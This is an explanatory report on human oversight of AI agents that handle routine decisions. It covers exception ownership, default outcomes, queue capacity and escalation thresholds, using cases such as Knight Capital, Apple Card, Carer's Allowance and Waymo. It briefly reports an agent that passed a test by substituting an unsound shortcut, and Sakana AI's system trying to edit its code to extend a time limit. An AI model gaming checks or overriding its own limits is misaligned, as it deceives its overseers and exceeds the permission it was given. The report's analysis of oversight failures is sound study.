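# Human oversight when AI agents take over routine decisions: exception queues, audit gaps and accountability

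## What changes when an agent takes over routine decisions

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising software that acts on an organisation's behalf. People approve what the software proposes, watch it run, settle the cases it passes on and check afterwards what it did. Much of this work now concerns routine decisions. These are frequent decisions of a known type, usually made under a written policy, such as whether to refund a customer, pay a small insurance claim, clear a new account or accept a minor change to a program's code. Each one matters little to the organisation. Where an agent makes most of these decisions, people make the rest and remain formally responsible for all of them.

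### Agents and delegated discretion

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that uses software tools to carry out a task with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which it plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Under this definition, a language model that drafts one reply to one request is not an agent. "Plans" here means that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

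Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, such as an order database or a payment system. The harness can also hold approval checkpoints, at which the loop stops until a person agrees. How much an agent does alone is therefore partly a choice for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. (The developer is the organisation that builds it.)

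Software could settle refunds long before language-model agents existed. A typical rule-based system pays if the item came back within thirty days, the barcode matches and the price is under a limit, and it sends everything else to a clerk. Somebody wrote each condition, and the retailer can trace any outcome to the condition that produced it. Rule-based systems can also have loops, as Reid and colleagues note, but language-model agents differ in being general-purpose. An agent can take in a rambling email, a photograph of a cracked lamp and the courier's delivery record, and then settle a case that nobody wrote a rule for.

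Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that people who use an agent delegate discretion, meaning the judgment about which procedure to follow, as well as action. Suppose a retailer's policy promises a refund for goods that arrive damaged. To automate that with rules, someone at the retailer must first decide what counts as damage. With an agent, nobody has to decide this in advance, and the agent interprets "damaged" case by case. Its interpretation may be inconsistent because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Two customers who describe the same crack differently may get different answers.

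Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does. In their fieldwork, a computational biology laboratory was testing agents on ordinary research tasks, including comparing how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted procedure is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used only the fly whose track had the most labels to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the substitution only when they retraced the agent's steps.

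This is one anecdote from one laboratory, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show why a correct output is weak evidence of a sound procedure. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer in an equally tidy file. An earlier case involved a cruder shortcut. In 2024, Sakana AI was testing an automated research system under a time limit, and when experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

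### Before, during and after

People can supervise an agent before, during or after it acts. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a **human on the loop**, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In **review after the fact**, someone examines all finished decisions or a sample of them and corrects what is wrong.

Oversight terms vary considerably between papers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply "human in the loop" to any active participation in a system's operation, including giving feedback and labelling data. The narrower sense is more useful here because only it implies that no money leaves the retailer until a person has agreed. Passi and Singh use different categories. Their "real-time monitoring" covers both watching and mandatory approval, and their "steering"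 covers everything people set before the agent starts: its instructions, the tools it may use and the sums it may spend.

Each form of oversight has drawbacks. If people must approve every action, the agent loses much of its practical value because it saves them less time. Monitoring the agent as it works takes less time per decision, but someone must notice a problem while the agent is still acting, often faster than a person can read. Review after the fact fits most easily into a working day but comes too late for anything irreversible. Refund decisions are only partly reversible, since a retailer can still pay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused but will find it harder to recover money from one it wrongly paid. Deployers usually combine these forms of oversight, for instance by requiring approval above a certain sum and reviewing a sample of the rest.

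### A refund office, before and after

The following example is invented, and its numbers are there only to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day. An agent settles 9,500 of them and passes the other 500 to people. A case that the agent or a rule passes to a person in this way is an exception. Suppose that 1% of the settled cases are wrong and that nobody flags them. Then

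0.01 × 9,500 = 95

wrong decisions a day go through as silent errors, or nearly 35,000 a year if the office never closes. The agent is right 99% of the time on the cases it settles, which many managers would happily accept.

None of the 95 silent errors is among the 500 exceptions, because the agent passes a case on when it detects a difficulty, and it detected none in these. Even if staff handled every exception perfectly, there would still be 95 silent errors a day. Customers will bring some wrong decisions to light, but mostly wrongful refusals, since a customer who was wrongly paid has no reason to complain. A manager who judged the agent by customer complaints would therefore conclude that it was too strict, even if most of its errors were overpayments.

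Reid and colleagues say agents do well in software engineering partly because a program can check their output and errors surface quickly. They contrast this with law, where verification takes a qualified practitioner. Refunds are simpler than law, but a refund paid in error does not cause a crash that would reveal the mistake.

The job has changed more for the staff than the drop from 10,000 cases to 500 suggests. Before the change, a clerk who handled 100 requests a day met about five hard ones, spread among the easy ones. If the cases the agent passes on are roughly the ones people also find hard, all of the clerk's cases are now hard, and the clerk may no longer get through 100 a day. The match will not be exact, because an agent may pass on a trivial case when a photograph is blurred.

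Easy cases gave tired clerks some rest and let new staff learn on hundreds of plain cases before they met a strange one. Handling these cases also helped staff notice wider problems. A clerk who refunds forty kettles of the same model in a week knows that something is wrong with the kettle and will probably mention it to someone. An agent may refund all forty, each correctly under the policy, without anyone at the retailer hearing about the problem. The retailer could commission a report to pick up such patterns, but someone first has to realise that the clerks used to point them out informally.

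### Bainbridge's argument

Control rooms went through a similar change decades earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on studies of process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automation may expand the problems with human operators that it was supposed to eliminate. In her account, designers consider operators unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them whatever the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to how anyone will perform them. These are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

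Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring the system, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The problem is worse because operators have to take over when conditions are abnormal and running the plant takes more skill than usual.

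According to Bainbridge, knowledge also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

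Operators also lose their sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had time to build up that picture and has to act on very little information.

Watching is no easier, because vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the organisation installed it because it takes more into account than a person can, and does so faster. The person can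 only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Some of this applies poorly to a refund office. No refund has to be decided within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Staff with 500 exceptions a day are also kept busy. She allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience through their normal work, and the same should be true of clerks who deal with frequent exceptions, although they now see only odd cases and have few ordinary ones to compare them with. The person most like her operator is whoever supervises the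 other 9,500 decisions, since nearly all of them are right, very little happens, and the supervisor didn't make them.

Mitchell and colleagues connect Bainbridge's irony directly to AI agents. People who move from doing a task to passively receiving information about it lose track of the situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, yet they must stay alert enough to intervene at the right moment. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that associate long use of AI systems with weaker critical thinking and vigilance, but they describe the evidence that the irony applies to agents as still emerging. Bainbridge's own paper also argues from other people's studies, in industries where operators worked with a physical process. It gives good reason to expect trouble in a refund office but doesn't estimate how much.

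### How far organisations have gone

The most specific recent figures come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms. It gathered responses from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, including the detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents. The uses they reported overlap:

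| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. So the invented retailer is well ahead of most British financial firms, at least where the decision goes directly to a customer. But these percentages are shares of firms and don't measure the proportion of decisions that agents make. A bank with one small experiment counts as much as a bank whose agents act thousands of times a day. It is also a little worrying that 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards while only about half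 reported ongoing monitoring.

Adoption looks similar worldwide, though the evidence is less clear. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting agents, but more than half of these (29% of all firms surveyed) were still running pilots.

The better surveys of business as a whole cover AI in general and do not single out agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, or around 10% of those surveyed. Some 18% of businesses used AI, and the share is 32% when weighted by employment because larger firms use it more. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI said that it only augmented their workers' tasks and replaced none of them. Those answers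 are now most of a year old, which is a long time in this field, but they suggest that handing decisions over outright was still the exception among American firms last winter.

When a deployer hands routine decisions to an agent, as the retailer has, human oversight can fail in three places. Some of the 500 exceptions may have no owner, meaning a particular person with the duty and the means to settle them by a given time. The people who approve or watch the agent's work may not understand it well enough to judge it. The retailer may also have no adequate record or check for whole classes of decision among the 9,500 settled cases. This last failure, called an audit gap, can go unnoticed until a regulator asks why the agent refused a particular customer.

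## Exceptions and who owns them

The hypothetical retailer's agent passes 500 refund requests to people each day. Exceptions like these are not necessarily difficult, and the agent might well have settled any one of them correctly. Why a request is passed on matters more than how difficult it is, because the reason determines which errors people have a chance of catching.

### Why a case reaches a person

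Sometimes the agent produces a request for help instead of a decision. The retailer might instruct it to do this when the photograph is unclear or the customer's story conflicts with the courier's record. This can catch odd cases that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

A fixed rule works however confident the agent is. If the retailer sends every refund above £200 to a clerk, the harness can enforce the limit without input from the model. But a rule catches only what somebody thought to measure. An amount limit will send the clerk many honest claims for sofas but miss dishonest claims for kettles, and a customer who learns of the limit can split one large claim into two small ones.

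The person affected may also complain. Complaints can bring in facts that were not available to the agent or to any rule, such as that the courier left the parcel at the wrong house. But they come after the decision, and only from people who notice the problem and have the energy to pursue it. A complaint is an exception only if it reaches a person. If the agent answers and closes the complaint itself, the customer has received two automated decisions that nobody at the retailer has seen.

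Silent errors don't become exceptions because the agent was confident, the amount was under the limit and nobody complained. A manager who counts exceptions therefore learns how often the agent was unsure, how often claims were large and how often customers objected, but not how often the agent was wrong. Lowering the limit from £200 to £50 would turn some silent errors into exceptions, but clerks would also have to read many more correct decisions. The other way to find silent errors is for staff to pick out settled cases and check them.

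### Five tests of ownership

An exception owner is a named person or role responsible for settling the exception by a deadline, with the authority, time and information to do so. If any of these is missing, the exception has no owner, even if the organisation chart shows one.

When exceptions have no named owner, it is usually because they go to a shared inbox. If twelve clerks can open the refund queue, each can reasonably assume that someone else will take the unpleasant case at the top. The owner can be a role rather than a named person, since people go on holiday, provided that one identifiable person fills it on any given day.

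Authority is missing when the clerk who receives a case is not allowed to decide it. Suppose the agent passes on every refund above £200, but clerks can only approve refunds up to £150. The clerk can only read the case and forward it to a supervisor, who is the real owner if the case has one.

A manager can also make someone responsible for exceptions without giving them time to handle them, by adding the work to a job that already fills the day. Staff also lack time when more exceptions arrive than they can settle.

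Clerks need to know what information the agent had and what it has already done. If the agent's note is just "damage unclear" and the photograph is missing, the clerk must either guess or write to a customer who has already explained the problem.

Each exception needs a deadline so that managers can tell when it is late. A manager who watches only the number of open cases will see much the same figure whether staff clear the oldest first or keep clearing the easy ones and leave forty others for months. The deadline also has to reflect the harm a delay could cause, since thirty days may be tolerable for a dispute over a kettle but is too long for a frozen bank account.

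### What happens if nobody acts

Every exception has a default outcome, which is what happens if nobody acts on it. The software applies a default even if nobody at the organisation chose one. The request can go ahead, fail or wait, and each outcome disadvantages different people.

| Default | Refund request | New bank account | Change to program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The retailer may pay a false claim | The bank may let in a fraudster, who then robs others | Users may get faulty code |
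| Refuse | An honest customer loses the money | An honest applicant has no account | Users lose a useful repair |
| Hold | The customer waits while the retailer keeps the money | The applicant waits without an account | Users live with the old fault |

A customer whose case is held indefinitely has in effect been refused, but has no reason for the refusal and no letter to appeal against. Going ahead with a request usually favours the person who made it, unless the organisation can recover the money later.

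If the default outcome for unworked exceptions loses the organisation money, the loss will probably show up in its accounts, but if customers bear the loss, the organisation may hear very little about it. Leaving the queue unworked can even look like a saving.

### The evidence on AI agents

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public example from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent passing cases to people when nobody owned them. The lack of examples is weak evidence of good practice, since few organisations publish what happens in their queues.

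The best measurements come from a company where exceptions had owners. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site. Alibaba assigned every chat that its AI customer-service agent handled to a worker, who remained responsible for it and could take it over. A separate algorithm alerted the worker when it detected a question beyond the agent's abilities or a frustrated customer.

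The agent handled 11,069 chats in this way. The algorithm escalated 44.1% of them for technical reasons and 8.6% because the customer was frustrated. Workers stepped in on their own initiative in another 12.3%, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0% alone. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

After technical escalations, chats took 19.1% longer, but customers rated them about as highly as the matched chats and were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. When the algorithm escalated chats for frustration, they took 40.8% longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who came back rose by 6 percentage points. When workers stepped in unprompted, ratings fell by 0.52 points and repeat contacts may have fallen slightly.

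All these chats had a designated owner, so ownership can't explain the difference. Timing probably explains part of it. The frustration alerts tended to come late, when the chat had already gone badly, and workers then sent fewer messages and put less effort into finding a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of winning these customers back. Angry customers may also differ from the customers they were matched with in ways that the matching missed. Customers rated only 17% of chats in the whole experiment.

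Customers also rated the chats that the agent finished alone 0.86 points lower, although they came back no more often. So a good deal of dissatisfaction can build up without any case reaching a person. The lower ratings don't show that the agent made silent errors, because customers may just have disliked its manner.

Some British doctors' surgeries use an AI telephone receptionist called Emma, which takes callers' messages for the staff. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, describes a system that struggled with Yorkshire accents. One patient rang four times without making herself understood and almost gave up. Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI Emma, you're fired* describes another practice, where patients learned how to force Emma to put them through to a receptionist. The queues then built up again, and the practice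 decided to end its contract.

Healthwatch Doncaster also heard of practices with better access and happy patients, and concluded that results depended heavily on how each practice set up and supported the system. It warned that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. The Doncaster patient's problem arose before the queue, since a caller whom the system cannot understand may never get into it. None of this evidence shows that messages sat in a queue with no owner.

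Older automation has left much better records of exceptions that nobody owned. The following three cases involved conventional software, not AI agents, and in each one an outside investigator obtained detailed evidence of how the organisation handled its warnings or disputes.

### Knight Capital: recipients without an owner

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of trading errors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, investigated and set out the details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

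Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market, and a technician missed one. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Some of the new orders carried a marker that activated it. Knight had also changed the code after 2003, disconnecting the part that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

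Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails about an error to a group of Knight staff. The emails, which began at about 8:01, named the order software and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they came in.

The emails therefore had recipients, but nobody was responsible for acting on them. Someone who knew they mattered would have had nearly an hour and a half to act before the market opened. It's debatable whether the emails were exceptions, because nobody at Knight had decided that this kind of message should prompt a person to step in. If most such messages had been harmless, ignoring them would have been sensible until that morning. The SEC concluded that either a procedure for including the emails in Knight's monitoring or a simple second check of the installation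 could have prevented the losses.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the monitoring tool didn't show the account's $2 million limit. Knight had no procedure for such incidents and had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology staff looked for the cause while the software kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Trading continued by default, and Knight bore most of the cost, though its trades also moved the prices that other investors paid.

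### Apple Card: disputes between two companies

Knight's warnings stayed inside one firm, but Apple Card disputes involved two. Apple launched the card with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. Apple designed the screens through which cardholders could dispute a transaction, and Goldman agreed to investigate the disputes. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued orders against both companies.

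According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple, a cardholder with a dispute filled in a short form on the phone and sent a message. In June 2020 Apple added a second form for certain kinds of dispute. If the cardholder didn't complete it, Apple did not send the dispute to Goldman. This happened tens of thousands of times over the next year or so. Neither company followed up with the cardholder or investigated, and neither had made clear that a dispute would not be investigated if the second form was unfinished.

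Goldman formally owned the disputes and had the authority to decide them, but they stayed with Apple, which wasn't responsible for deciding them. In effect, the disputes were refused by default, though nobody announced it. Some cardholders waited a long time for money they were due, and Goldman reported some of them negatively to credit agencies before either company had reviewed their disputes.

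Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes that did reach it. American law gave the bank 30 days to acknowledge a billing dispute and at most 90 days to resolve it. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman found that the bank sent about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 resolution letters late or not at all. Having a named owner and a legal deadline did not ensure that these disputes were handled properly.

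Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that the disputes system was "not fully ready", though the same presentation reported no significant obstacles to launching. The contract allowed Apple to seek $25 million for each 90 days of delay that Goldman caused. Everyone could therefore see what a late launch might cost, but cardholders would bear most of the harm from an unready queue.

Apple paid a $25 million penalty. It told Banking Dive that it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's description of its conduct and that it had worked with Goldman to fix "inadvertent issues" quickly. The CFPB ended the Apple order on 22 September 2025 and waived any alleged non-compliance, according to its *Apple Inc* page. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* pointed out that this released Apple from a five-year monitoring period after less than a year.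 Goldman's order required it to pay $19.8 million to consumers and a $45 million penalty. In July 2026, the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* page showed no early termination of that order.

### Carer's Allowance: alerts left on purpose

Carer's Allowance is a British benefit, worth £83.30 a week in 2025–26, for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. A carer may earn up to £196 a week from a job. Someone who earns a penny more loses the whole £83.30 for that week.

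Since autumn 2018 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Carer's Allowance, has received automatic alerts when payroll data from the tax authority show a carer's earnings above the limit. A caseworker has to check whether an alert means an overpayment, because the carer may have allowable expenses or may already have reported the change. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, found that from 2020–21 to 2023–24 the DWP processed only about half of the alerts. This was deliberate, as the original business case asked for enough staff to process half, which would meet the department's savings targets.

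The caseworkers had the authority to decide and could see earnings back to 2019. Nobody had time to handle the other half of the alerts, and there was no deadline for doing so. The system deleted an alert after 187 days if nobody had acted on it and no new alert had arrived for the same carer. Each new alert restarted the 187 days, so a case could stay in the queue without ever reaching the top. Sayce heard of one that had been there for more than five years.

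Meanwhile the DWP carried on paying. Normally that default would favour the recipient, but the department later reclaimed what it had overpaid. At the 2025–26 rate, a carer who went slightly over the limit every week for a year would owe

52 × £83.30 = £4,331.60

even if the extra earnings came to less than £100. In 2023–24 over 1,000 carers learned that they had been overpaid between £5,001 and £10,000, and more than 300 owed even more. These figures cover overpayments from all causes, so they don't measure the damage from unworked alerts alone.

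Some overpayments never produced an alert because staff had to switch alerts on by hand for each claim, and until October 2024 the computer system didn't prompt them to do it. When they forgot, an overpayment was a silent error that staff couldn't have found by working through the queue.

The DWP processed 76% of alerts in 2024–25. The government then provided money to clear the backlog and check every new alert in 2025–26.

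A separate fault concerned how staff counted earnings. In 2020 the DWP issued guidance that left them almost no room to average pay that varied from week to week, and Sayce found this inconsistent with the regulations. The later reassessment of past cases concerns that guidance, not the neglected alerts. Faster checking would have reduced the debt but not fixed the error, because a caseworker who applied the guidance on the day an alert arrived would still have reached the wrong answer.

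### When it makes sense to leave exceptions alone

The DWP's reasoning was not absurd. Checking costs money, and no organisation is obliged to spend £6 of a clerk's time to save £2. If *p* is the chance that a check changes the outcome, *L* the loss it would then prevent and *c* the cost of the check, a check is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one in five of the invented retailer's doubtful £10 refund claims is false, and examining each claim takes £6 of a clerk's time. A check then saves 0.2 × £10 = £2 on average, which is less than it costs. The retailer should pay all of these claims and give the clerks more useful work.

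This works because the retailer loses the money itself and the loss stays at £10 however long the claim waits. The retailer would save even more by refusing all the claims by default, but four in every five customers are honest and would each lose £10. *L* has to include losses to other people, or the default that shifts losses onto them will look best. It also helps if a manager with the authority to do so has openly decided to leave these claims alone, because that manager then owns the whole class of exceptions, even though nobody works on the individual ones.

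The decision to leave half the Carer's Allowance alerts unchecked was deliberate, but it met none of the other conditions. The business case concentrated on savings to the government and left out what late discovery would cost carers, whose debts could grow every week. It was also doubtful whether the DWP was leaving the right half, because its algorithm ranked alerts by type and by how often the carer was paid, and ignored how far earnings exceeded the limit.

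About a quarter of the alerts that staff checked led them to find or prevent an overpayment. If the ranking had worked, that proportion should have fallen when the DWP went from checking about 50% of alerts to checking 76%, but Sayce found that it stayed much the same. This suggests that many of the unchecked alerts were about as valuable as the checked ones, and that the DWP stopped when it met its target, while checking was still worthwhile.

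Checking half the alerts was still far more than the DWP had managed before. From 2016 to 2018 an earlier system found an average of 3,220 cases a month worth investigating, but managers asked the team to investigate 380. The DWP can also do something short of a full check. It has since piloted text messages to carers who may be going over the limit, which at least lets them act before the debt grows. If it had also checked a few hundred randomly chosen alerts from those it planned to ignore, it would have learned years earlier what it was leaving in the queue.

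## How many exceptions people can handle

The DWP worked out how many alerts its caseworkers would process before it switched the alerts on. Many organisations probably find out how much their staff can handle only after a queue has formed. Simple mathematics explains why a queue can get long while staff still have free time.

### How waits grow

Take one reviewer who clears *m* cases an hour on average. If *a* cases an hour arrive at random, and *a* is smaller than *m*, the mean wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

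*a* / (*m*(*m* − *a*)) hours

"At random" means that a case is as likely to arrive at one moment as at any other, whatever came before it. The formula also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order, that nobody withdraws one, and that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. If an average case takes three minutes, *m* is 20.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait |
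|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 22 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Between the second and third rows, the work rises by 19% and the wait nearly quintuples. Reviewers can't use a quiet period to work on cases that haven't arrived yet, so the backlog from a busy period clears only when they have free time later. They have 12 free minutes an hour at 16 arrivals an hour, and three at 19. At 22 they have none, and the backlog grows by two cases an hour for as long as the arrivals continue. A reviewer who is idle for a fifth of the day can keep the wait short, and a manager who fills that time with other work will lengthen it.

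The 57 minutes is a long-run average. If a reviewer started every morning with an empty queue, the average wait would not reach 57 minutes within a day. Waits would also be half as long if every case took exactly three minutes. But exceptions are the unusual cases, and if a few take an hour each, waits will be longer than the formula predicts.

In the invented refund office, 500 exceptions over an eight-hour day make 62.5 an hour. Four reviewers who each clear 20 an hour can handle 80, so they are busy 78% of the time. If they share one queue, the multi-reviewer version of the formula gives a mean wait of about two minutes. If the retailer instead assigns cases at random to four separate queues, the mean wait is about 11 minutes, because one reviewer may sit idle while another has six cases waiting. The shorter wait favors a shared inbox, and the retailer can avoid the ownership problem if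 its software gives each case to the next free reviewer, who then owns it.

Now suppose that the share of requests the agent passes on rises from 5% to 8%. On a monthly chart this may look minor, since the agent still settles 92% of requests. But the office now receives 800 exceptions a day and can clear 640, so the backlog grows by

800 − 640 = 160

cases a day. After five working days 800 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait ten working hours even if nobody skips the unpleasant ones. Hiring a fifth reviewer would raise capacity to 100 an hour, which exactly matches the arrivals and leaves no free time to absorb a busy spell. With a sixth, the office could work off the backlog at 160 cases a day, so it would take a week to undo the damage of a week.

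Three minutes a case is also optimistic. Each clerk used to handle 100 requests a day, and most of those were easy. At that pace, four clerks would clear 400 exceptions a day and fall behind by 100 a day, even at the original 5% exception rate.

### When exceptions arrive together

The formula treats each exception as unrelated to the last, but exceptions often have a common cause. A courier's broken scanner can leave a thousand parcels without a delivery record, or a supplier can ship a batch of cracked lamps. The developer can also update the model behind the agent, causing it to escalate the kinds of photographs it handled the day before. Copies of one agent tend to get stuck on the same thing at the same time, whereas twelve clerks would each have found different things confusing.

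If one such event adds 300 exceptions, the four reviewers, with spare capacity for 17.5 cases an hour, need about 17 working hours, or just over two days, to clear them. Ordinary customers also wait during that time, and the daily average of 500 does not show this delay.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo's cars are very different from office agents, but they also pass doubtful cases to people. A car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it has made the safest choice. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests led to a backlog, with delays that added to congestion on already overwhelmed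 streets.

Fortune reported that Waymo cars stopped at intersections, some in the middle, with their hazard lights on, and that one resident counted five at the traffic lights outside his apartment. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

A car waiting for an answer stays where it is by default, and if it is in a traffic lane, it blocks everyone behind it, including other Waymo cars. Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have had to free particular cars before others could move. Before Waymo published its account, Smith also speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could produce spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. In the formula, *a* then rises with the wait instead of staying fixed.

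*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar problem in computer networks, where programs that get no answer try again, adding load just when capacity has fallen. Likewise, a customer who has heard nothing about a refund for three days writes again, and unless the retailer's software attaches the second message to the first, the queue holds two cases about the same refund.

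Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

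Waymo attributed the requests to confirmation rules from its early deployment. It said the rules had worked in smaller outages and that it was refining them to match its current scale. It was also giving the whole fleet more information about power outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively", and it promised to improve its emergency procedures.

So the main technical remedy was to make the cars ask less often. That may well be right, because if remote staff nearly always confirmed what the car already planned to do, the check took a lot of time and prevented very little. But Waymo gave no figures for how often staff changed a car's decision, how many requests they received or how long the delays were, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the check provided or how far short the staffing fell. Information about power cuts will also do little to help if the next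 event that confuses every car at once is a flood. Koopman's proposal to stop the service early is cruder, but it works whatever the cause, provided that somebody has decided in advance how long the queue can get before the service stops.

### Where to set the threshold

A deployer can reduce the number of exceptions by changing the rule that creates them. Often a program gives each case a risk score, and the system escalates, or passes on to a person, every case that scores at or above a threshold. As with the £200 limit on refunds, a lower threshold means fewer missed errors but more false alarms (cases that were fine), and only better scoring can reduce both.

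A queue also changes which checks are worth making under the earlier rule, *p* × *L* > *c*. The cost *c* now has to cover more than the clerk's time, because each extra case also delays the cases behind it. The total waiting that builds up in an hour is *a* times the mean wait, or

*a*² / (*m*(*m* − *a*))

and the slope of this expression gives the effect of one more case. With one reviewer and *m* = 20, an extra case at 16 arrivals an hour adds about 1.2 hours of waiting, made up of its own 12 minutes and an hour spread over other people's cases. At 19 arrivals an hour it adds about 20 hours.

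A threshold that makes sense on a quiet day is therefore too low during a backlog, so a deployer might adjust it to the length of the queue. One objection is that a customer's chance of human attention would then depend on how many other customers had problems at the same time.

The threshold can't catch errors that produce no signal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but something flagged a problem in only 31%. An AI model read and labelled the runs, and because all of them had failed, the figures don't show how often agents go wrong. They do suggest that any threshold that relies on agents to raise an alarm would miss many mistakes.

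### Turan's tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who performs worse as cases pile up. In this model, escalating everything is a mistake even when missed errors are expensive and reviewers are cheap.

The model uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan deliberately included many hard ones and labelled all 125 by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard program then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the others.

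Turan also assigned costs. Letting through an action that should be blocked costs 50 points, and letting through one that needed approval costs 5. Escalating a safe action costs 1, as does escalating one that should be blocked. With a perfect reviewer, escalating all 125 actions would cost

42 + 31 = 73

points, which is less than the cost of letting through two actions that should be blocked. The cheapest policy under these costs was to escalate almost everything. The guard could avoid every miss only by raising a false alarm on nearly every safe action. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a milder one would shift the result.

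The next step was to replace the perfect reviewer with one who tires. Reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of cases the reviewer has already seen, *n*, and a capacity, *C*:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases. The share of dangerous actions it catches then falls to 90% by the 30th case, 50% by the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them. Dangerous actions include everything that needed approval or should be blocked.

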